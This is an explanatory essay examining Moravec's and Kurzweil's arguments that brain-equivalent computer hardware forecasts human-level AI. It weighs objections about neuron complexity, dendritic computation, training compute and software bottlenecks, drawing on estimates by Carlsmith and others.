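# Does Brain-Equivalent Hardware Imply Human-Level AI? The Main Objections

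## What does it mean for computer hardware to match the brain?

Since the 1970s, several researchers have tried to use the speed of computers to forecast human-level AI, a system able to do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. They estimate how many operations per second a machine would need to do the work of a human brain, then extend the trend in computer speed and price until it reaches that number. A computer that fast is called brain-equivalent hardware, and hardware parity is the point when one exists or becomes cheap. The best-known of these forecasters is Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought a similar argument to a much larger audience. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes a later example, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated a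 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052.

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave it for the brain. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina gets through about ten whole images a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection from video. The rest is multiplication:

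- 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, Moravec's unit)
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the size of the brain relative to the retina = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Nearly all of the risk is in the last line, where Moravec assumes that a small piece of retina is representative of the whole brain. He acknowledged this in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, calling it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The estimate also depends on what is measured. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² per second. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. For the 1998 figure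 he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the estimate rose by another factor of ten.

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is also for efficient software that reproduces what each group of a thousand neurons accomplishes, using whatever method suits a computer. Spread over 100 billion neurons, it comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. Copying a brain cell by cell would require a faster machine.

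Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about 1/30 of his brain's power to the unusual demands of chess, and concluded that the chess figure was consistent with his estimate for the brain.

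Their agreement gives Moravec's estimate a little support, but not much, because nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. If Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power, an efficiency of 1/300 would have sounded about as plausible. The comparison would have counted against Moravec's estimate if a machine had needed far more than 10¹⁴ instructions per second to play at Kasparov's level, but Deep Blue did not.

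### Moravec's dates

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass the brain figure within a decade. He did not expect AI to come from them, because he saw little reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine imitating one person when millions of people were available. He thought the important date was when the hardware would cost about $1,000. He expected this to happen in "cheap machines in the 2020s", and more exactly in "home computers before 2030".

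Human-level machines were to follow some years later. In *Rise of the Robots*, written about a year after the paper, Moravec expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He also said it would count against his view if robots still lacked specific human or animal skills once they had enough computing power to match a whole brain.

Sources disagree about what Moravec forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a long critique of such forecasts by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with an imaginary Moravec who uses the book to predict strong AI for about 2010. Moravec expected in the book that a supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by that year. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec himself (1998) recalls that the book predicted humanlike performance on $10,000 personal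 computers in forty years, or by 2028.

The 2010 date assumes that AI arrives as soon as one giant machine is fast enough, but Moravec wrote in 2004 that by the mid-1980s, before the book came out, he had already stopped expecting an AI supercomputer. So 2028 looks like the fairer reading. The supercomputers did come early. Yudkowsky dates the first 10¹³ machine to 2008, but Moravec wrote in 2004 that several already existed, and that Virginia Tech had just built one from 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars.

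### Does hardware set the pace?

Besides predicting that the hardware would arrive, Moravec made the stronger claim that computing power decides how fast AI improves. When he was a student at Stanford in the 1970s, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec's experience with robot vision convinced him that computers were far too slow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the things people do naturally, such as seeing. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", comparing AI to early aviation, in which inventors with weak engines agonised over wing design.

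As evidence, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, notes that computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS, which he rated at the level of an insect. Budgets had shrunk as fast as prices, so AI programs went from ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s to million-dollar machines in the 1970s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations by the late 1980s. By then prices could hardly go lower, and the power available to AI programs began to rise, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. In those same years programs learned to read print and take dictation, and a van steered itself for more than 95 percent of a trip across the United States. Chess was an exception that supported his case, because chess programs had improved throughout, and computer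 makers had always lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned Moravec's argument, asking whether the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one available. If the typical one matters, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Hanson also pointed to a selection effect. Many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields seemed limited by a lack of computing power, and had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by a lack of knowledge. Nothing in Moravec's history shows that faster machines would have helped with those problems.

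Moravec replied to the second point that the others had made a "giant mistake", because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous speed as well as enormous stores of knowledge. He was stating his view more than arguing for it. He answered the first point with a small model in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the brain needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Their machines reach parity with the brain in year 20, and in the model AI arrives at the same time. If half the researchers are dismissed and their salaries are spent on hardware, the date moves up to year 19. If only ten remain, each with a ten-million-dollar supercomputer, parity comes in year 14, but Moravec thought ten people could not get through the necessary trial and error by then.

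This is a large concession, because somebody has to do the trial and error, and trends in computing don't measure how long that takes. Moravec agreed that if a few researchers received a huge amount of computing power overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". His considered claim was that computing power was the scarcest input under the conditions of 1998. The model is also looser about dates than *Rise of the Robots*, which leaves no gap between cheap hardware and finished AI. Elsewhere in the same exchange, he spoke of working towards "AI around 2020".

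### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil's estimate was a hundred times higher. In *Long Live AI* (Forbes, 2005), he estimated that a functional equivalent of the whole brain would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020.

Kurzweil has denied in print more than once that fast hardware is enough, though critics often take him to have argued that it is. After the philosopher John Searle, who holds that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, reviewed one of his books in 1999, Kurzweil wrote to The New York Review of Books that adequate computing power is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of intelligence. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* repeats the phrase, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* records, and calls the software "even more critical". He expected to get that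 software by reverse-engineering the brain from scans, whose resolution he believed was doubling every year, and he expected both the hardware and the software to be ready by 2029. His forecast therefore depends on a hardware trend and a software trend, and the software trend is much harder to check.

### Running a mind and training one

The retina calculation estimates running compute, the operations per second needed to run a finished system. It leaves out training compute, the total number of operations used to produce the system through learning.

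Moravec distinguished the computing power needed to run a robot from the power needed to train it. He wrote that a robot can receive a copy of what another machine has learned, whereas an animal has to learn everything for itself. He imagined big computers at the factory, "maybe" with 1,000 times the power of the one inside a robot, which would work through large sets of examples and distil the results into programs for the robots to run. If the robot needs 10¹⁴ instructions per second, the factory machine performs 10¹⁷, or about 3 × 10²⁴ instructions in a year of continuous work. He gave no derivation for the factor of 1,000, and none of his parity dates depend on it. A forecaster who expects AI to appear when the hardware to run it becomes cheap is assuming that somebody has already paid for the training.

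### When the hardware arrived

Supercomputers were the first machines to reach estimates of the brain's computing speed. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) predicted that the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008. Forbes reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L ran at that speed in August 2005. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10¹⁵ in 2008, and Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ in 2011.

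Home computers reached Moravec's figure for the brain in January 2025. The RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, went on sale that month for $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces RTX 5090 for $1,999, 5070 for $549* (2025) lists it at 104.8 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, just over 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers, per second). Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion, but that counts operations on much less precise 4-bit numbers. Moravec described one of his instructions as something like adding two ten-digit numbers, which takes about 33 bits, so the lower figure is the fair one. American consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the card's price is also close to the $1,000 he forecast. His hardware forecast, made 27 years ahead, was remarkably good.

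The forecast concerns speed, but Moravec also estimated the brain's memory, at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses (the junctions through which one neuron influences another). The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less.

The price of the chips that AI companies buy is the best guide for the higher estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, a common format in AI work, that is nearly 9 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar. Performance per dollar had been growing by about 49 percent a year, and the figures in the last column below are based on that growth continuing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged in 2020 that the middle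 estimate, 10¹⁵ operations per second, was more likely than not to be enough.

| Estimate for the brain (operations per second) | Cost in AI chips, end of 2025 | When $1,000 would buy it, on trend |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | about $1,100 | 2026 |
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | about $11,000 | around the end of 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | about $114,000 | 2037 |

These are prices for bare chips at their theoretical top speed, so a working computer costs more and does less. Even at these prices, matching the brain in 2025 cost more than a hundred times what Kurzweil predicted for 2020. On Epoch AI's figures, a single H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second and cost $30,000 that year, so ten of them matched Kurzweil's estimate for the brain for $300,000. The AI chips sold in the last three months of 2025 add up to more than 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, or about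 half a million brains by Kurzweil's estimate and fifty million by Moravec's. Prices are still falling. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia puts the cost of a given amount of AI output on its newest system, Vera Rubin, at about a tenth of the cost on its GB200 system.

### Four steps from hardware to intelligence

A forecaster needs four steps to argue from a fast computer to human-level AI, and each of the main objections applies to a different part of that argument.

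1. **The estimate of the brain is right.** People who believe that neurons compute far more than Moravec allowed reject this step. If they are right, parity has yet to come. But at the recent rate of progress each extra factor of ten costs less than six years, so the brain has to exceed the estimate by many orders of magnitude before the delay becomes a long one.
2. **Suitable software will exist.** Here the objection is that nobody can read the date of a discovery off a chart of computer prices. It applies with full force even if 10¹⁴ is exactly right.
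3. **The system can be trained.** A machine fast enough to run a mind may be far too slow to produce one by learning, and learning also takes examples or experience, which have to come from somewhere. Critics who call software the bottleneck often mean this as well.
4. **Running the system amounts to intelligence.** Searle and others deny that computing power, in any quantity and with any program, supplies understanding. Their objection would survive the complete success of the other three steps.

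A critic can raise any one of these objections alone, but combining them takes some care because one can undermine another. For instance, if computers are still thousands of times too slow, then the failures of present-day AI are poor evidence that software is holding it back.

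## Do neurons compute far more than Moravec assumed?

Moravec's estimate allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions per second. Critics objected in 1998 that neurons may compute far more than that, and neuroscientists have since found much better evidence for the objection.

### Is the retina a fair sample?

In the same exchange as Hanson, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina can stand in for the rest of the brain. The retina is flat, highly optimised and fairly uniform in layout, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might fit in much more computing. Sandberg also thought Moravec should have scaled up by number of neurons. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too low. This looks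 like a slip, because Moravec had multiplied by 100,000 and a smaller multiplier would lower the estimate.

Sandberg's other calculation does give a higher number. It treats the cortex as a set of columns, each with about 100 neurons that act as one unit:

- 30 billion neurons ÷ 100 = roughly 10⁸ columns
- 10⁸ columns, each linked to about 1 percent of the others = 10¹⁴ links
- 10¹⁴ links × 100 spikes (electrical pulses) a second = 10¹⁶ events a second
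- 1 instruction per event = 10¹⁰ MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure

Sandberg's calculation depends heavily on the figure of 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts the average neuron at 0.1 to 1 spike a second, partly because the brain's energy supply could not support much more. At that rate, Sandberg's calculation gives a result at or below Moravec's estimate, unless each column passes on the spikes of all its hundred neurons, in which case most of the gap remains. Moravec rejected the whole approach of counting switching events, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it".

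Another commentator, Paul Hughes, asked why Moravec treated neurons as on/off switches. Neurons contain microtubules, protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Hughes thought Moravec's estimate would have to rise at least a hundredfold if these take part in the brain's computing. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher at Nicholas Copernicus University, answered that he saw no evidence that they do. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour, already describes neurons in a dish very well. Plant and animal cells of every kind also have microtubules, so if microtubules took part in computing, it would be hard to see why minds depend so much on brains.

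Moravec himself gave a more general answer, which was that his retina calculation started from the output of a whole piece of tissue and so already included everything that contributes to that output, including any contribution from microtubules. I think this is the right kind of answer to Hughes, but it works only if Moravec knew everything the retina does and the rest of the brain works in much the same way.

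Moravec did not know everything the retina does. Carlsmith notes in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), that it also anticipates motion and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the spikes of the retina's output cells suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, compared with Moravec's 10⁹. Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures and thinks the networks may well use many more operations than the task requires.

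The difference between the retina and the cortex is a bigger problem. Moravec admitted that the retina is not typical of the brain, but argued that the error could go in either direction. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually tightly because it has to be thin and transparent, or may have had more freedom to improve the rest of the brain. However, Carlsmith points out that some prominent kinds of computation in dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, do not happen in the retina. Moravec's measurement covers every mechanism in the retina, but it leaves these out.

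### Computing in the branches

Each unit in an artificial neural network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a single function. Neuroscientists call this simple model a point neuron because it ignores the cell's shape. In a real neuron, the dendrites do some of the computation before signals reach the cell body.

Much of this depends on the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many synapses. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) explains how it works. When a signal arrives, the chemical glutamate binds to the receptor, but a magnesium ion still blocks the channel. The ion leaves only if the voltage in that stretch of dendrite is already high, usually because several neighbouring synapses are active at about the same time. Current then flows in, the voltage rises further, and the branch produces an NMDA spike that lasts 50 to 100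 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres. Ten inputs close together can therefore have a much larger effect than ten scattered over the dendritic tree. Dendrites also produce brief, local sodium spikes, and calcium spikes that can spread widely and make the cell fire a burst.

In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel modelled a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, as a small two-layer network. Each branch adds up its inputs and applies its own nonlinear function to the total. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs and determines whether the neuron fires. According to Carlsmith, the two-layer model explained 94 percent of the variation in a detailed simulated neuron, compared with 82 percent for a one-layer model.

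The extra layer adds little computation in Carlsmith's illustration, where a point neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations per time step and the same neuron with ten branches needs 1,120. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a general limit on the increase. Because dendrites form a tree, a neuron cannot have more branch functions than inputs, which caps the increase at about elevenfold in this example. But this limit assumes a model that performs an operation for every input at every time step. In a model that does so only when a spike arrives, 100 or 1,000 branch functions, updated every millisecond, could multiply the computation by 100 or 1,000.

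An often-cited result in this debate comes from Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020), who recorded from dendrites in human tissue and found a new kind of calcium spike. The spike is largest when the input only just reaches the threshold and shrinks when the input is stronger. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* that a branch like this can compute "exclusive or" (XOR), meaning that it responds to either of two inputs but not to both together. A single point neuron cannot do that. Gidon's team recorded the spikes in real cells but demonstrated the XOR in a computer model. An artificial network needs only a handful of units to compute XOR, so the result counts against equating one neuron with one artificial unit but does little to undermine an estimate that allows 1,000 instructions a second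 per neuron.

### A deep network for every neuron

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) estimates how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one neuron, and its result is a much more serious challenge to Moravec's assumption. The researchers fed random patterns of input to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from rat cortex and recorded its voltage and spikes. They then trained networks of various sizes to predict the cell's voltage and spikes in each millisecond from the same inputs.

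Reproducing a textbook neuron, which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, took a network with one hidden unit, while reproducing the rat neuron took seven layers of 128 units each. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's research centre in Jerusalem, gives a figure of 600 to 900 artificial units per neuron, about the total in five to seven layers of 128.

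When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to reproduce the neuron's behavior. So most of the difficulty comes from the local spikes that these receptors produce. In a model of a mouse neuron, a single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units, which suggests that a whole neuron requires a deep network because many branches act at once.

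Human neurons are probably even harder to imitate than rat neurons. Shapira and colleagues report a 2024 comparison in which networks of a given size consistently imitated human neurons less well than rat ones. Simulated human neurons from the upper layers of the cortex could also produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for rat neurons. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the total dendrite length of such cells averages 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. These comparisons do not give a multiplier for computing power, but a factor of about two would matter little beside the next number.

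### Twenty-four doublings

Carlsmith worked out what it would cost to run the seven-layer network for every neuron in the brain:

- First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 units = 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps
- Six more layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million
- Total: about 10 million per millisecond, or 10¹⁰ per second
- 10¹⁰ × 2 operations per step × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

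That is 20 billion operations per second for each neuron, 20 million times what Moravec assumed. Closing the gap takes a little over 24 doublings of computing power. If the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec supposed in his reply to Hanson, the delay is 24 years. At the 49 percent yearly improvement that Epoch AI measured, the delay is 42 years, and $1,000 buys enough computing to match a brain in about 2068.

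This would badly damage Moravec's forecast for cheap machines but matter less to a rich laboratory. At late-2025 prices, the chips for one such brain cost about $23 billion, and the AI chips sold in the last three months of that year would have been enough for two.

### Copying a neuron and doing its job

The figure of 2 × 10²¹ is the computation needed to imitate every neuron, millisecond by millisecond, whereas Moravec's software only has to get the same results. By analogy, Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but that does not mean a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can.

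A real example is a neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions. Its complicated electrical activity seems to amount to taking a logarithm, multiplying and adding. Simulating that activity faithfully would take a lot of computation, but if only the answer mattered, a program could do the arithmetic directly.

Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether cortical neurons are different by teaching one to do something that needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence for the high estimates. One of his advisers, Paul Christiano, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

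Seven layers are only an upper bound, even for imitating a neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues stress that a much smaller network might do as well, and that they tried only two kinds of network. Theirs also wastes computation because it has no memory. It reprocesses the recent past every millisecond, and by Carlsmith's count each input enters 4,480 multiplications in the first layer alone.

The "expressive leaky memory" neuron avoids this by storing a few values that fade at different speeds. It multiplies each input once, sums the inputs on each branch and feeds the sums to a small network that updates the stored values. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) describe the model's largest versions as more complex than cortical neurons. If a model like this could imitate the rat neuron in 10,000 steps per millisecond instead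 of ten million, the estimate for the brain would fall to 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and the delay would shrink by 17 years.

Spieler and colleagues tested whether complex neurons are worth the extra parameters (adjustable values) they need. They gave their networks a fixed number of parameters and varied how many went to adding neurons and how many to making each neuron more complex. The best networks at adding spoken digits and predicting Wikipedia text letter by letter were between the two extremes. When the team quadrupled the number of parameters for the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 stored values each to 1,024 neurons with 25. So the very simple units of mainstream AI may not be the best choice, but putting all the parameters into a few complex neurons is worse.

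Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, gave each unit of a standard image-recognition network several dendrites while keeping the number of parameters the same. The new networks learned only about as well as the old ones, but they needed as few as a quarter of the neurons, which reduces traffic between layers. This suggests that dendrites save wiring more than they add computing power. The units had no memory of their own, which may be why the benefit was smaller than in the work on leaky memory neurons.

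Jones, Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination*, found that simulated branching neurons, unlike single-layer units, can learn to tell signals apart purely by which inputs vary together. This fits the two-layer model of a neuron, which takes little compute to run.

None of this proves that neurons are simple. Models that just add up the activity of a few other cells predict the output of mouse neurons very well, but *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows why this is weak evidence of simplicity. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to three inputs arriving together on one branch. An additive model captures 55 percent of the available information about the neuron's output when the observer can see every synapse, but 98.9 percent when the observer sees only one combined signal at the cell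 body, because that signal hides most of what the model would have missed. A coarse model may still be enough for Moravec's kind of software. But it would have to predict well in every situation that matters to behaviour, and neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure what a neuron does with its inputs in a behaving animal.

### Memory

Moravec's estimate of memory has drawn less criticism. He allowed one byte, or eight bits, per synapse, and Sandberg agreed. That looks generous, because among the studies Carlsmith collects, Bartol and colleagues (2015) put the minimum at 4.7 bits, enough for about 26 different strengths, and most of the others give lower figures. The number of synapses is less certain. If the brain has 10¹⁵ of them, the top of Carlsmith's range, 4.7 bits each would take nearly 600 terabytes, about six times Moravec's total.

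### Four ways to estimate the brain

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

| Method | What it does | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Adds up the cost of modelling the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can approximate | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ (Moravec's retina figure), 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ (neural networks of the retina), 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ (visual cortex) |
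| Limit | Asks how much an ideal computer could do on the brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Compares how fast information moves in brains and in computers | from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

He puts most weight on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives 0.1 to 1 spike a second, and he allows 1 to 100 operations per spike. The top of the range would also cover a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, though he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary. His central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and he sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates.

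The limit method is a useful check on the figure of 2 × 10²¹. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and computers erase bits whenever they do ordinary arithmetic. If every neuron did the work of a seven-layer network, the brain would be within a factor of four of the most arithmetic that 20 watts could power. That seems unlikely but not impossible, because the brain may compute in ways that erase fewer bits.

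Moravec's estimate could be too low, but the objection probably overstates the error. If the true figure is 10¹⁷, the top of the mechanistic range, $1,000 will buy that much computing in about 2043.

### What the brain's material does for free

The brain may also owe some of its efficiency to what it is made of. Currents that meet in a dendrite add up by themselves, and a synapse stores its strength in the same place where it uses it. A digital computer has to fetch two numbers from memory, add them and store the result. On this argument, a digital machine can do anything the brain does, but will always be less efficient than hardware whose physics suits the computation.

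Moving data takes a lot of energy. Wu and colleagues cite about 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules to fetch them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. Hu and colleagues contrast the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that leading AI models consume, but this comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because one data centre serves many people at once.

A count of FLOP/s leaves out data movement, and the communication method gives a rough idea of how much that matters. Carlsmith cites an AI Impacts estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on the ratio of communication to arithmetic in supercomputers. That is 10 to 300 times his central figure, or 6 to 14 years of progress at the recent rate.

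Moravec's own calculation partly avoids this problem, because he rated computers with benchmark programs that test memory as well as arithmetic. The graphics card that reached 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2025 would get a lower rating on such benchmarks, because a program that spends much of its time waiting for memory runs well below the card's top speed.

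## Is software, not hardware, the bottleneck?

Even if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right and a $2,000 graphics card matches it, somebody still has to write the program. Critics have said since the 1990s that this is the hard part, though they disagree about why.

### Speed or knowledge?

Hanson objected that some fields of AI lacked knowledge, not speed, and Moravec answered that intelligence needs a great deal of both. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would speed up the gathering of that knowledge, and Moravec never quite answered. He agreed that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted. He hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for this work, since a robot has to get its data from the physical world and can't rely on a human user.

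Most of the knowledge came from the internet instead, where people had already written much of it down. Turning that text into a working program took an enormous amount of computing. So the fields that researchers thought lacked knowledge also lacked computing speed, but faster computers would not have helped until somebody found a way to learn from raw text.

Duch, who took part in the same exchange, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s that set targets for how many logical inferences its machines would make per second. "Not much came out of it", he said. He thought AI's classic problems, such as representing knowledge and common sense, needed the right structure as well as speed. He said chess has a relatively simple structure, while Go is much harder and everyday thinking harder still.

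The Fifth Generation is a weak test of Moravec's forecast, because every computer of its time fell far short of his estimate of the brain's computing power. It does show that making computers faster at the wrong operation achieves little. The history of Go programs supports both men. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016 using neural networks that took a great deal of computing to train, but Deep Blue's style of search had never come close to that level of play on any machine.

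Moravec replied to Duch that scale matters much more than AI researchers thought. A human brain is only about 1,000 times the size of a mouse's, and nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that AI researchers had been using computers a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, but it doesn't show that scale is enough, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's and elephants don't have human-level intelligence.

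Moravec's other reply was that evolution found intelligence by blind trial and error, in small steps that each brought some advantage, so engineers should be able to find it too. He estimated that this took at most 10¹⁸ trials, counting every animal that failed. That is still so many that engineers would have to learn far more from each trial than natural selection does. He thought they could, partly because they can study the solutions evolution found.

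The argument implies that success is likely eventually, but not when. Hanson made a similar complaint about Moravec's model of researchers and computers, in which AI arrives in the year the hardware reaches parity. To derive a date, he said, Moravec would need to know how many trials the job takes, what each one costs, and how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. Hanson added that if extra researchers never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap and then hire millions of people.

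### Does software improve like chips?

In Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes a "reverse Moore's Law" in which programs grow slower and more bloated as chips get faster. His new laptop was far faster than the one he had ten years earlier, but indexing its files for searching ran overnight instead of taking about an hour. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks, and doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. Large programs also fill up with old code that nobody dares to replace.

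All of this is true of ordinary software, where programmers write the rules by hand. But Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, and programs of that kind are the relevant ones for forecasting AI. They learn from data, so a faster machine can improve them without anyone rewriting the code.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different argument in 2011, against Kurzweil. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets it out. Human-level AI needs software, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to succeed by 2045. They thought a "complexity brake" slows research, because each deeper level of a natural system takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to explain.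 *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which they also say that breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. AI Impacts more usefully criticized them for offering no measure of progress in either brain science or AI. Knowing that progress is slow and that much work remains isn't enough to predict whether the work will be finished by a particular year.

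Allen and Greaves were right about the brain, which neuroscientists still understand in far less detail than the two had in mind. They were wrong to apply the complexity brake to all three routes. They wrote that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software". But engineers have since built programs that hold conversations, write code and prove theorems by training large networks whose workings they understand only partly. This also counts against Kurzweil, who expected to get the software from brain scans.

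### The speed needed depends on the method

Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even if software improved as smoothly as chips. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they have no graph of the second and know almost nothing about the third. A mistake about either of these can ruin the forecast.

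The brain is one data point for how much computing a mind needs, and it was built by evolution's peculiar methods. Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from the brain's computing to forecasting it from the brain's power use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. He thinks engineers could eventually build a mind that needs fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip could do one after another with less computation.

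The comparison with watts goes too far, because giving a learning system more computation usually improves it, whereas using more electricity to run the same computation does not. But the general point is sound, and it could mean that AI arrives sooner as well as later. If 10¹⁴ operations per second is enough, a gaming PC may already be able to run a human-level mind, and only the algorithm is missing. Memory bandwidth may be an obstacle, however. A top gaming card moves one or two trillion bytes a second to and from its memory, so reading one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses even once a second would take 50 to 100 cards. Nobody has written a program that stores the same knowledge compactly enough to avoid this problem.

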